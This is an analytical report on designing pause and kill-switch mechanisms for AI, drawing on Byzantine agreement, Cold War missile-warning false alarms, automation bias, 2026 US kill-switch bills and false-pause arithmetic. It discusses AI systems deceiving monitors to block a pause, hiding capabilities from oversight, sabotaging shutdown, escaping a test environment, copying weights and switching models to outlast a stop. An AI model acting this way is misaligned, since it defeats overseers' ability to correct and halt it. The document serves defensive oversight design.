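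If the developer and the AI system both want to avoid a pause, they could block it without cooperating. The pause fails if the developer silences its own two channels and the system separately deceives a third. A designer should therefore count how many channels everyone with an interest in blocking a pause could silence in total. The designer should also count how many channels everyone with an interest in forcing a pause could trigger, because two rivals who each control one channel could together halt a third company.

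Concern about rivals favors a 3oo4 threshold, while concern about the developer or the AI system favors 2oo4. The argument for 2oo4 is that people notice a forced pause and can investigate and reverse it, whereas a blocked pause may go unnoticed until the harm is done. This argument is weaker if pausing is itself dangerous, as it could be for an AI service that a hospital depends on.

### When the parties counting the votes may lie

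If several parties count the votes, there is no single counter to attack. The developer, a cloud provider, an auditor and a regulator might each collect the four signals, work out the result and stop whatever part of the work they control. But a dishonest party could tell the auditor there is an emergency and tell the cloud provider there is none. The honest parties would then count different votes, and some would act while others did not.

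Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), analyzed this situation as one in which generals must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. A commander sends an order to the others, who can compare what they received. Their solution has to meet two conditions:

- All honest recipients follow the same order.
- If the commander is honest, they follow the order that the commander sent.

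Without signed messages, this is possible with f liars only if there are at least 3f + 1 participants, so one liar requires four participants and two require seven.

Three participants are too few to tolerate one liar. Suppose A sends a signal to B and C, who then tell each other what they received. B hears "pause" from A, but C claims that A said "continue". If A is honest and C is lying, B must pause. If A is the liar and sent them different signals, B hears exactly the same things, so B must still pause. In that case C received "continue" from A and, by the same reasoning, must continue. B and C are then both honest but do opposite things, which breaks the first condition.

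Adding a fourth participant, D, solves the problem. A sends its signal to B, C and D, each of them passes on what it received to the other two, and each follows the majority of its three values. If A is honest and sends "pause" but D lies about it, B and C each have two reports of "pause" and at most one of "continue", so both pause. If A is the liar and sends "pause" to B and C but "continue" to D, all three honest participants have two reports of "pause" and one of "continue", so they all pause. If A sends nothing to a participant, that participant uses a default agreed in advance, which for a safety system could be "pause".

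To take a 2oo4 vote, the four parties run this procedure four times, each sending its own signal once. All the honest parties then have the same four votes. One liar can't force a pause, because a pause takes two votes. It can't block one either, because the three honest parties still signal. With two liars, the honest parties are no longer guaranteed to agree, even though, going by the first table, blocking a pause should take three.

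The number of channels needed depends on whether one trusted counter tallies the votes. If one does, and a pause requires k of N votes, f channels that report falsely can neither force nor block a pause as long as k is at least f + 1 and N is at least k + f. The smallest such system has 2f + 1 channels, or three when one channel reports falsely. Several counters that cannot rely on each other need 3f + 1 channels because they must also agree on what each channel reported.

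Signatures remove this extra requirement. If nobody can forge A's signature and everyone can check it, C can no longer invent a message from A. If A signs contradictory messages, B and C can show them to each other, see that A lied and apply the same fixed rule, such as pausing. Three participants can then cope with one liar. Lamport and colleagues give a method that copes with any number of liars, f, in f + 1 rounds of messages, counting the commander's first message.

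A signature proves who sent a message but not that its content is true. Lamport and colleagues note that when an input device is faulty, the method ensures only that every honest processor uses the same input, even if that input is meaningless. Stolen signing keys would also let an attacker send false messages in someone else's name, so storing all four keys with one supplier would bring back the shared weakness.

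The methods also assume that messages between honest participants arrive and that recipients can tell when one is missing. In practice, the parties would have to set a time limit and treat any message that hasn't arrived by then as missing. With a short limit, they could mistake a slow network for a dishonest party, but a long one would delay the pause.

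## The missile-warning false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

A reactor's protection system acts on its sensors' vote without human approval. In the American and Soviet missile-warning systems of the Cold War, sensors and computers could raise an alarm, but officers had to judge whether an attack was real before anyone could answer it with nuclear weapons. Officers had to make that judgment during false alarms on November 9, 1979, on June 3 and 6, 1980, and on September 26, 1983.

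NORAD, a US-Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, collected American missile warnings and sent its analysis to three other command posts: the Pentagon's command center, a backup center in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers.

### Two kinds of sensor

American satellites watched for the infrared glow of a missile's burning motor, and ground radars then looked for the missile in flight. The practice was to treat an attack as confirmed only when both had detected it. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, calls this "dual phenomenology" and describes it as a fundamental feature of the system. Something that causes a false alarm in one kind of sensor is unlikely to cause one in the other. In 1960, for example, a radar in Greenland picked up echoes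 from the moon and reported a missile attack, but a satellite would have detected no burning motor.

Reactor shutdown systems rarely require measurements of different quantities to agree before they trip. Missile-warning designers could require this kind of agreement, because a long-range missile has to fire its motor and then fly through the radars' view.

Waiting for radar to confirm a satellite warning used up roughly half the time available. A missile from the Soviet Union took about 30 minutes to arrive. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a history based on declassified records, satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning and the main radars about 15. Missiles from submarines near the coast left even less time.

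Because of the delay, a radar that showed nothing was also no evidence against an attack until the missiles should have come into the radars' view. The *coincidence window*, which is the engineering term for the time within which separate signals must arrive to count as agreeing, therefore had to be at least about ten minutes.

### Training data at NORAD, November 1979

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines, and the other command posts received the same warning. The data came from a test scenario that had got into the live system, but NORAD's staff could not tell this at first and began the procedures for a real attack.

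Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the 1979 false alarm to President Carter in a report attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a memo by Odom, a White House military aide. Within a minute of the alarm, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites were working normally but showed no launches, and that the radars showed no submarine missiles. The officers could check this because, as Hart and Goldwater explain, the satellites and the newer submarine-warning radars sent data directly to all four command posts as well as through NORAD's computers.

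The deputy director for operations at the Pentagon center called a *threat assessment conference*, which brings senior commanders onto the line. By Brown's account, the participants judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, from when the test data appeared to when NORAD assessed that there was no attack.

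By then, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the airborne command post from which the president would direct a nuclear war, without him aboard. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. The Union of Concerned Scientists says instead that missile crews went on their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown's account is probably more reliable. He had reason to be reassuring, but he was reporting to the president within two weeks and admitted that the launches of the fighters and the command post needed correcting.

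NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that investigators could not reproduce the failure after four months of tests. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it, although newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors had refused for lack of money. After the failure, the Air Force set up a separate test facility for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress.

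### A faulty chip, June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two incoming missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's staff called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but SAC's duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display then cleared, and the crews shut down the engines but stayed aboard. SAC's display next showed missiles launched from Soviet territory, and a little later the Pentagon's screens showed missiles launched from submarines.

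Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any pattern a real attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different attacks.

Officers took much longer to end the alert than to decide that the alarm was false. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to make sure that everyone knew there was no attack, but such a conference automatically triggered other precautions. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. The president's airborne command post had taxied into position but stayed on the ground. The conference ended about 32 minutes after the first false display, and SAC stood its crews down a minute later.

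NORAD then ran its equipment in the same configuration to try to reproduce the fault, which recurred at 3:38 p.m. on June 6. SAC and the Pentagon again received indications of an attack that did not appear on their direct sensor displays. According to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, some SAC crews started their engines, but the president's command post did not move and the officers settled the matter without a threat assessment conference. NORAD again dismissed the warning within minutes.

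Investigators traced both alarms to a 46-cent chip in the equipment that put NORAD's analysis into messages for the other posts. NORAD sent these messages continuously so that each post could see that its line was working. They had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. A minor version of the alarm had occurred on May 28. Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not make the chip fail again, so the diagnosis was likely but not certain.

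GAO put more of the blame on the design, which did not check outgoing messages properly. The fault was in the outgoing messages, which NORAD could not see, so SAC's screens showed an attack while NORAD's were clear. NORAD added a display of outgoing messages, a check that each message matched the data behind it, and a separate format for testing the lines.

AI monitors that send regular "all is well" messages could have the same weakness. If the routine message differs from an alarm in only one field, a small fault can turn it into an alarm. A fault could also turn a real alarm into a routine message, which would be harder to notice.

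### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of a Soviet bunker south of Moscow, where officers checked warnings from a new satellite system before passing them on. The system reported one missile launched from the United States, then four more.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) argue in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the satellite had probably detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds above a missile field in Montana. The satellite, the field and the sun were almost exactly in line, so the clouds could have acted as mirrors. This explanation is a reconstruction from the satellite's orbit, but it fits a change the Soviet Union apparently made the next year, when it began using another satellite to watch the same fields from a very different angle so that the sun could not blind both at once.

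Petrov decided that the alarm was false because he reasoned that the United States would start a war with a massive attack, not with five missiles. According to Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm*, he also distrusted the satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual. But the radars gave up to 15 minutes of warning and the satellites perhaps 30, so for about the first quarter of an hour the radars would have shown nothing even in a real attack. Forden and colleagues do not say how long Petrov took to decide.

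Petrov took no action, and there is no sign that Soviet forces did either. But the decision may not have been his alone. The computers may have sent the warnings straight to the General Staff, which seems to have been calling him for more information. Investigators later examined his conduct, and he believed they wanted to blame him for the system's flaws.

### What the two-sensor rule could catch

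The Soviet alarm began with a sensor error, which a second sensor using a different physical principle can often expose if there is time to wait for it. Some American alarms also began with sensor errors. On October 3, 1979, one of three radars on the West Coast indicated with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon, according to Odom's *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). The radar had picked up part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. A falling rocket reflects radar much as a missile does, but its motor is no longer burning, so a satellite would not confirm a launch.

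The rule could not help when a missile was real but harmless, because both kinds of sensor could detect a launch without showing where the missile was going. In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four missiles from submarines as part of troop training, and one missile's possible paths included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980).

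In November 1979, a training scenario appeared on the display as an attack already detected. In June 1980, a faulty chip altered messages that NORAD's computers had finished analyzing. Both false warnings arose downstream of the sensors, so a rule about which sensors must agree did not apply to them. The fault at Salem also came after the vote, but it stopped a real command from reaching the rods.

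The direct lines from the sensors saved the situation. They were meant to give each post a second calculation of a submarine attack, but they also let officers check NORAD's display against the sensor data. The protection was uneven, however. For missiles launched from the Soviet Union, the other posts could check the display directly against the satellites, but data from the radars that watched for those missiles went only to NORAD.

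An AI company might send the output of four independent monitors to one dashboard and ask an engineer to confirm each alarm. If the dashboard fails, the engineer will confirm or dismiss alarms based on its faulty display. To add an independent check, the engineer needs a way to read the monitors, or the machines themselves, directly.

The repairs at NORAD addressed the faults that had already appeared, but GAO reported in 1985 that false warnings had continued. NORAD had kept no records of false messages from its computers and communications equipment before June 1980, so its staff could only estimate that there had been two or three a year.

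### Why the default is the reverse of a reactor's

A reactor shutdown system can count a dead channel as a vote to trip because an unnecessary shutdown does far less harm than a missed one. It would be reckless to design a missile-warning system that counted a dead line as a vote to launch, since a mistaken launch could start a nuclear war.

Let π be the chance that an alarm is real, M the cost of failing to act on a real one, and F the cost of acting on a false one. Acting is the better choice when the expected cost of doing nothing is higher than that of acting:

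πM > (1 − π)F, or π > F / (F + M).

Suppose, for illustration, that failing to trip a reactor in an emergency is 10,000 times worse than tripping it needlessly. The reactor should then trip whenever the chance of a real emergency is above 0.01%. A nuclear launch on a false alarm could start a nuclear war, and nobody can call the missiles back. Delaying a launch during a real attack would also be terrible, but a country whose submarines survive can still retaliate. If the mistaken launch is 100 times worse than the delay, the commander should launch only when more than 99% sure that the attack is real.

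If nobody responds to an alarm, or the evidence is still unclear when time runs out, the default should be the action that would do less harm if it were wrong. A reactor shuts down, and a missile force does not launch. An AI pause is closer to the reactor case if the work can resume from a saved copy and nobody urgently depends on it. That favors *pause by default*, where activity stops unless people show within a fixed time that the alarm is false.

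Whether to pause at every alarm also depends on π, the probability that an alarm is real. If a missed AI emergency is 100 times worse than a false pause, pausing makes sense when more than about 1% of alarms are real. If only one in 1,000 is real, pausing every time would do more harm than ignoring the alarms, and the company would need better alarms before making pausing its default.

The American system had different defaults for different steps. Before June 1980, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack, because the crews had only minutes to escape and could easily shut the engines down. Launching the weapons required many more decisions by senior military and civilian leaders. After the false alarms, SAC told the duty officer to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers, under most conditions. An AI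 company could similarly let one alarm restrict an agent's network access but require more evidence to stop a whole service.

Even the minor steps carried some risk, because the other side might see them. Journalists asked whether Soviet officers could read an American alert as the start of an attack and respond with one of their own. A US defense official would not rule this out.

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system was a partial exception to the rule that silence means no action. The Soviets developed it during the 1980s to retaliate if an attack had killed the country's leaders. According to the National Security Archive, losing contact with the leadership was one of the conditions for a launch, along with signs such as nuclear explosions. A few officers in a bunker would still have had to send the order. The designers worried more about a surprise attack that prevented any reply than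 about a mistaken launch.

### How far to trust the person who confirms

Brown told Carter that the 1979 alarm showed the value of human judgment, and many people tell Petrov's story to make the same point. But the sample is biased, because if an officer had mistaken a false alarm for an attack and a nuclear war had followed, there might be few people left to write about it. The sample is also tiny. Even if the four alarms are independent trials, four correct judgments in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate as high as 53%.

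The record also can't show how likely officers were to dismiss a real attack, because none ever came. An officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at it would have been right every time. Petrov disbelieved the alarm mainly because five missiles were too few, and he would not have had that reason if the fault had produced 500. Nobody could answer from experience when Hart and Goldwater asked whether the American officers, who had seemed confused even after they recognized the June data as false, could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray data.

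Robert Gates, later the CIA director, wrote that the president would have had only three to seven minutes to order retaliation. In his account, William Odom woke his boss Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, with news of an attack. One minute before Brzezinski planned to telephone Carter, Odom called again to say the warning was false. The story is secondhand and its date is uncertain. The National Security Archive places it in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) places it in June 1980.

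In 1979 and the first half of 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about harmless events or changes to the sensors, and 147 more about possible threats. They averaged about seven conferences a day, and none of the events was an attack. Without this experience, the officers could hardly have recognized errors so quickly, but it also led them to expect errors. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote after the November alarm that he found the complacency about false alerts disturbing.

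The opposite habit is *automation bias*, in which people rely on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence themselves. Stein (2026) distinguishes two forms in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In an error of commission, the person follows the machine's wrong advice despite evidence against it. An engineer who confirms AI alarms could make either mistake, by assuming that all is well when the monitors raise no alarm or by accepting a monitor's mistaken reading of a log.

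The best numbers Stein collects come from a study of clinicians in 13 US states, in which accurate AI advice raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points and systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3. Explanations barely helped, leaving accuracy with biased advice 9.1 points below the baseline. In flight simulators, pilots who had said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert did so anyway. In Iraq in 2003, crews of the Patriot air-defense system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people, after the system classified them as threats. An analysis of those incidents blamed unwarranted trust in the system and training that had not stressed independent checks.

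Stein writes about the slow review of nuclear safety documents, for which he acknowledges there is little direct evidence. None of the studies measured how people confirm an AI pause. The evidence is also mainly about people trusting automation too much, while the missile-warning officers had more reason to trust it too little. Whether an AI company's staff come to trust their alarms too much or too little will probably depend on how often those alarms are false.

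If work pauses by default, it stops even when the reviewer is slow or absent, but a reviewer who cancels alarms out of habit can still let it continue. Asking a second person to agree may help less than it seems. Stein cites experiments in which teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had failed to flag. People made fewer errors when they felt personally accountable, and training that exposed pilots to deliberate automation failures reduced automation bias but did not remove it.

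A company could apply the second finding by mixing realistic test alarms with real ones and counting how many its reviewers wrongly cancel. It could then estimate the reviewers' error rate, which cannot be done from the missile-warning record. The pause system would have to identify the test alarms without revealing them to the reviewers, and the company would have to keep test and real alarms apart more reliably than NORAD did in 1979.

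## Kill-switch bills and who may order an AI shutdown

American politicians proposed several measures on shutting down dangerous AI systems in 2026. The most detailed is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on July 23. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or stop an AI system after certain incidents. A person would make the decision, as in missile warning, rather than a vote among instruments.

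### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The version of the bill that Lieu's office posted, dated July 13, covers AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to outsiders through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

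These companies would have to be able to stop the system from answering requests, cut off its users, suspend a single account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. They would also have to report any *covered incident* within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Four kinds of event count:

- Somebody, or the system itself, sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
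- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or gaining unauthorized access to its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

None of these counts during "red-teaming or other structured testing".

Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a covered incident had occurred. The company would then carry out the order, preserve the weights and records, and confirm that it had complied, and officials would verify its compliance. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the government would have no button of its own and no direct access to the company's servers.

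Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. That is nearly 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year, but about 15% of the daily revenue of one that earns $50 billion. A very large company might prefer to pay, although the Attorney General could also ask a court to intervene.

### Incidents the trigger might miss

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to two recent incidents. In one, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the other, by the office's account, the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models because they were so good at hacking.

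The trigger does not clearly fit either incident. OpenAI was testing its model, and the bill excludes structured testing. Lawyers could argue that the exclusion ended when the model got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing". The Anthropic models' skill at hacking is not a covered incident unless a model hides the ability or does something unintended with it.

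The Secretary also has to wait until an incident has occurred, whereas engineers choose a reactor's set point so that it trips before reaching the limit. The only numbers in the definition of an incident, ten deaths and $100 million, measure harm already done. The other three kinds of incident could occur before any harm, which makes them better warnings. But someone has to judge what a system's goal was or whether it hid an intention. A monitor can't report what a system has hidden from it, so evidence of concealment would have to come from another channel where the concealment failed.

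### Evidence, false alarms and restart

The bill sets no standard of proof and does not require evidence from a second, independent source. Much of the evidence would probably come from the developer, which may not want a shutdown and has 15 days to report. The Secretary could act sooner on other information and could subpoena documents.

After a mistaken order, the company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and failing to decide would count as a refusal. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order. A false shutdown could easily last five days, not much less than the week that the Saudi refinery lost to each false trip. The bill offers no compensation for a false shutdown.

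If officials do nothing, the system therefore keeps running before an order and stays shut down after one. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for a restart, whereas Salem's new breaker parts had to pass a specified series of tests before the reactor could run again.

The bill also does not explicitly require companies to test their shutdown mechanisms. Homeland Security could and should add this requirement in its rules, since Salem's breakers jammed even though technicians had tested them regularly.

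### The other proposals

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require AI companies to have a kill switch but let them decide when to use it. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill by unanimous consent on September 16, but Senator Rand Paul objected. Paul wanted a committee to study the risks first, and Kennedy thought that would cause more delay.

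*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions two Senate proposals besides Kennedy's, a ban on superintelligence from Bernie Sanders and a safety bill from Josh Hawley. None of the three had a date for a vote. Lieu and Moran's bill had not passed the House, and The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) described it as stalled by September 20.

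On September 18, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that gives officials and outside experts until November 16 to recommend changes to state law but does not itself require a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). In 2024 he vetoed a bill that would have required some developers to be able to shut their models down fully. This time he said that a kill switch "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to", according to The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*.

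The California plan could fill two of the gaps in the federal bill. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that the experts are to consider whether to have an independent organization regularly verify that the switch works, and whether to expand the state's definition of a critical safety incident to include loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. Governor Newsom named four advisers on September 23 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

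The British government has rejected calls for a kill switch, Hale (2026) reported on September 14 in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The quotation in the title points to a limit of any national switch, which can't stop systems that run in another country.

### One official instead of a vote

The House bill requires the Secretary to consult two other officials but not to get their agreement, which makes the decision a one-out-of-one (1oo1) vote. Suppose that each of the three, acting alone, would miss 10% of real emergencies and approve a shutdown in 10% of false alarms, and that their errors were independent. If all three had to agree, they would miss 27% of emergencies but approve a shutdown in only 0.1% of false alarms. With a two-out-of-three vote, both error rates would be 2.8%.

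The officials' errors would hardly be independent, though, because all three serve the same president and would probably read the same briefing. Requiring the briefing to draw on separate sources would be more useful than having the officials vote.

A single decision-maker has advantages. Congress and the courts would know whom to question about a bad decision, and the bill requires the Secretary to report each order to Congress. An official can also respond to an event that nobody foresaw when choosing the set points. That ability matters more for AI than for a reactor, because AI has no equivalent of the heated-rod experiments for determining set points.

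But consultation takes time, and the bill sets no deadline for it. If the Secretary is badly informed or wrong, no other channel can trigger the order. The Secretary may also hesitate to stop a leading American product against the president's wishes, or be too willing to stop one from a company the president dislikes. Court review offers some protection against a needless order but doesn't help if the Secretary fails to issue a necessary one.

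Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, criticizes kill-switch proposals for leaving it dangerously unclear who decides, what they shut off and when a shutdown is justified. The House bill is clear about who decides but weak on when a shutdown is justified, because that depends heavily on what the Secretary accepts as evidence.

This dependence would matter less if the Secretary's order were only a backup to an automatic pause, like the manual switch in a reactor control room. The bill does not prevent a company from pausing its own system, automatically or otherwise, without waiting for the government, but it does not require an automatic pause. The order also depends on the company's own shutdown mechanism, so it would fail if that mechanism did.

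### What a stop would act on

Someone who orders a shutdown also has to choose what to shut down. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 explainer by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes several levels at which people could intervene. Each level has an owner with technical control over it, who may not be the AI developer, and each allows both narrow and broad actions. The table's network and hardware actions are CSET's examples, and the others come from the House bill.

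| Level | Narrow action | Broad action | Likely owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| User access | Suspend one account | Cut off all users | AI company |
| Model | Disable one capability | Shut down the model | AI company |
| Network | Block one internet address | Disconnect many addresses | Network operator or AI company |
| Hardware | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect a data center | Data-center operator |

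Blocking an account or an address may be enough to stop a criminal who is misusing a hosted model. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several owners to act at once. But under the House bill, the Secretary could give orders only to the covered company, which might not operate the network or own the machines where the agent is running.

Feldgoise and colleagues want officials to work out where an incident is coming from, which action would stop it with the least disruption, who can take that action and how to verify that it worked. A two-out-of-four vote determines only whether to act, which is enough in a reactor because every trip does the same thing.

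Michael Vermeer of the research organization RAND says in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that stopping an AI within one building could be "trivially easy", because someone could cut the power or the internet connection. But an agent may not depend on one building, or even on one model. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, says in the same article that an agent also needs a *harness*, the program that gives the model a memory and a role. A harness may be only 20 to 30 lines of code and can run almost anywhere. If OpenAI cut off the harness, it could switch to a model from Anthropic, Google or a Chinese company.

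Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. That seems too pessimistic for many cases, because a harness can do little without a model and each company could refuse to serve it, though they would all have to refuse. Opening either of a reactor's trip breakers shuts it down, whereas an agent's alternative models are more like parallel wires, which carry current until every one is cut. If five companies each had an independent 90% chance of blocking the agent in time, all five would succeed only 59% of the time.

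An agent that had copied a model's weights to an outside server could keep running without any of these companies. The House bill treats unauthorized access to the weights as a loss of control, but shutting down the company's own service would leave the copy running.

### When a shutdown is not the safe state

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after a trip, and the shutdown is safe because the plant has pumps and water ready to remove that heat. Users of an AI service may not have prepared for a shutdown. In objecting to Kennedy's bill, Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions. If the model behind such software stopped, a hospital that relied on it would have to check prescriptions by hand, perhaps with too few staff. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises a similar concern about businesses.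 A security team that used the model to detect intrusions could lose it during an attack, possibly the one that prompted the shutdown order.

The House bill deals with part of this problem. Homeland Security would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing its rules. It would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the system down or moving its users to a backup or an earlier version. An earlier version helps only if it does not have the same fault. But an emergency order only has to be proportionate to the incident, and the bill does not explicitly require the Secretary to weigh the harm that the shutdown itself would do.

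That harm affects how much evidence an order should need. In the earlier example, pausing made sense when more than about 1% of alarms were real. If the pause did ten times as much harm, more than about 9% would have to be real.

Stopping a training run usually does much less harm than stopping a service, because the run can resume from a saved copy. A company could therefore reasonably halt training on fairly weak evidence. For a service that hospitals use, it might first disable one dangerous capability, and shut down the rest only on stronger evidence or once the hospitals had switched to a backup. The House bill is mainly about services. Its list of what companies must be able to stop does not mention training, and it may not cover a model that has no outside users yet.

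## A two-out-of-four pause trigger worked through with numbers

Nobody seems to have published a design for pausing AI by a two-out-of-three or two-out-of-four vote. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026), several monitors vote, but on whether an agent may take a single action. *Coordinated Pausing* describes a one-signal rule, in which developers stop certain work whenever a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. A forum post, *Dead-switches as AI safety tools*, proposes cutting off users after "enough early indicators" but gives no number. Under a California bill described in *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a chatbot whose user showed signs of crisis twice within 72 hours would have had to stop answering until a human moderator reviewed the conversation. The bill did not become law, and both signals would have come from the same source.

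The trigger below has four separate channels. Its error rates, speeds and costs are assumptions, meant to show how the parts of such a system affect each other. A real company would have to replace them with its own measurements.

### What the four channels would see

Suppose a company runs AI agents on computers it rents from a provider. Four channels can vote to pause the agents, and any two votes are enough.

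| Channel | What it sees | Time to signal | Who could falsify it | What it shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's behavior monitor | Agents' reasoning and actions | Minutes | Developer, AI system | Logs, with the evaluators |
| Provider's security telemetry | Network connections, logins, machine activity | Minutes to hours | Provider, intruder | Machines, with the monitor |
| Outside evaluators inside the company | Test results, logs, staff accounts | Days | Developer, by limiting access | Logs and staff, with the monitor |
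| Confirmed reports from affected third parties | Harm outside the company | Days to weeks | Rival, false witness | Possibly the provider's records, used to confirm a report |

The monitor and the evaluators are less separate than they look, because both rely largely on the developer's logs. The evaluators' independence also depends on who hires them. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI committed to the same arrangement. But *Response to Coordinated Pausing* warns that auditors who compete for clients may become lenient. Letting a regulator choose the evaluators would reduce that risk.

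The telemetry should come from the provider's own equipment so that neither the developer nor the agents can edit it. Even so, a provider may hesitate to vote against a large customer. Third parties have less reason to stay silent, but they usually notice a problem only after it has harmed them, and they may not know whose AI caused it.

Each channel also needs a rule for when to signal, and here the comparison with reactors is weakest. In a chemical process that *OperAItor* (2026) uses to test language models as plant operators, a protective circuit acts when the pressure in a column reaches 1.35 bar. There is no agreed equivalent for measuring AI danger. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty with a threshold of training computation, which people can measure precisely, but it indicates a model's size rather than what the model is doing. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then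 Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) suggests "tripwire capabilities", abilities that would require extra protection once a model had them. These are closer to the danger, but they still describe what a model could do rather than what it is doing.

For agents already at work, a company would probably have to use broken rules as signals, such as a connection to a forbidden internet address. A vote can work with such signals because it needs only a yes or a no from each channel. But the company would have to choose the set points mostly by how many false alarms it could tolerate.

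### How often false alarms would coincide

Let λ be the number of false alarms that each channel raises in a year, and τ the coincidence window in years. Together, N channels raise Nλ false alarms a year. When one arrives, each of the other N − 1 channels has a chance of about λτ of having raised a false alarm within the preceding window. A 2ooN vote therefore causes about

Nλ × (N − 1)λτ = N(N − 1)λ²τ

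false pauses a year, as long as λτ is small. With four channels and one false alarm per channel per month, λ is 12 and the formula gives 1,728τ.

| Rule | Coincidence window | False pauses a year |
|---|---|---|
| Any one signal | None needed | 48 |
| 2oo4 | One hour | 0.2, or one in five years |
| 2oo4 | One day | 4.7 |
| 3oo4 | One day | 0.16, or one in six years |

The number of false pauses is proportional to the length of the window and to the square of the false-alarm rate, so halving each channel's false alarms cuts false pauses to a quarter. A company could check these figures fairly soon. If it counted 48 false alarms in its first year, the true yearly average would probably be between 35 and 64, which would mean 2.6 to 8.3 false pauses a year with a one-day window.

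This arithmetic is valid only if false alarms are unrelated. Suppose that 5% of each channel's false alarms have a cause that triggers all four together, such as an authorized security test that nobody announced. Shared causes then produce 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 false pauses a year, however long the window is. With a one-hour window, unrelated alarms add only about 0.18, so more than three-quarters of false pauses come from shared causes. Shortening the window to a minute would leave nearly all of the shared-cause pauses. For any window under about three and a half hours, the company would prevent more false pauses by finding and removing shared causes than by shortening the window. It could, for instance, announce its tests to all four channels. In the reactor records described earlier, nearly all of the protection system's false trips happened during testing or maintenance.

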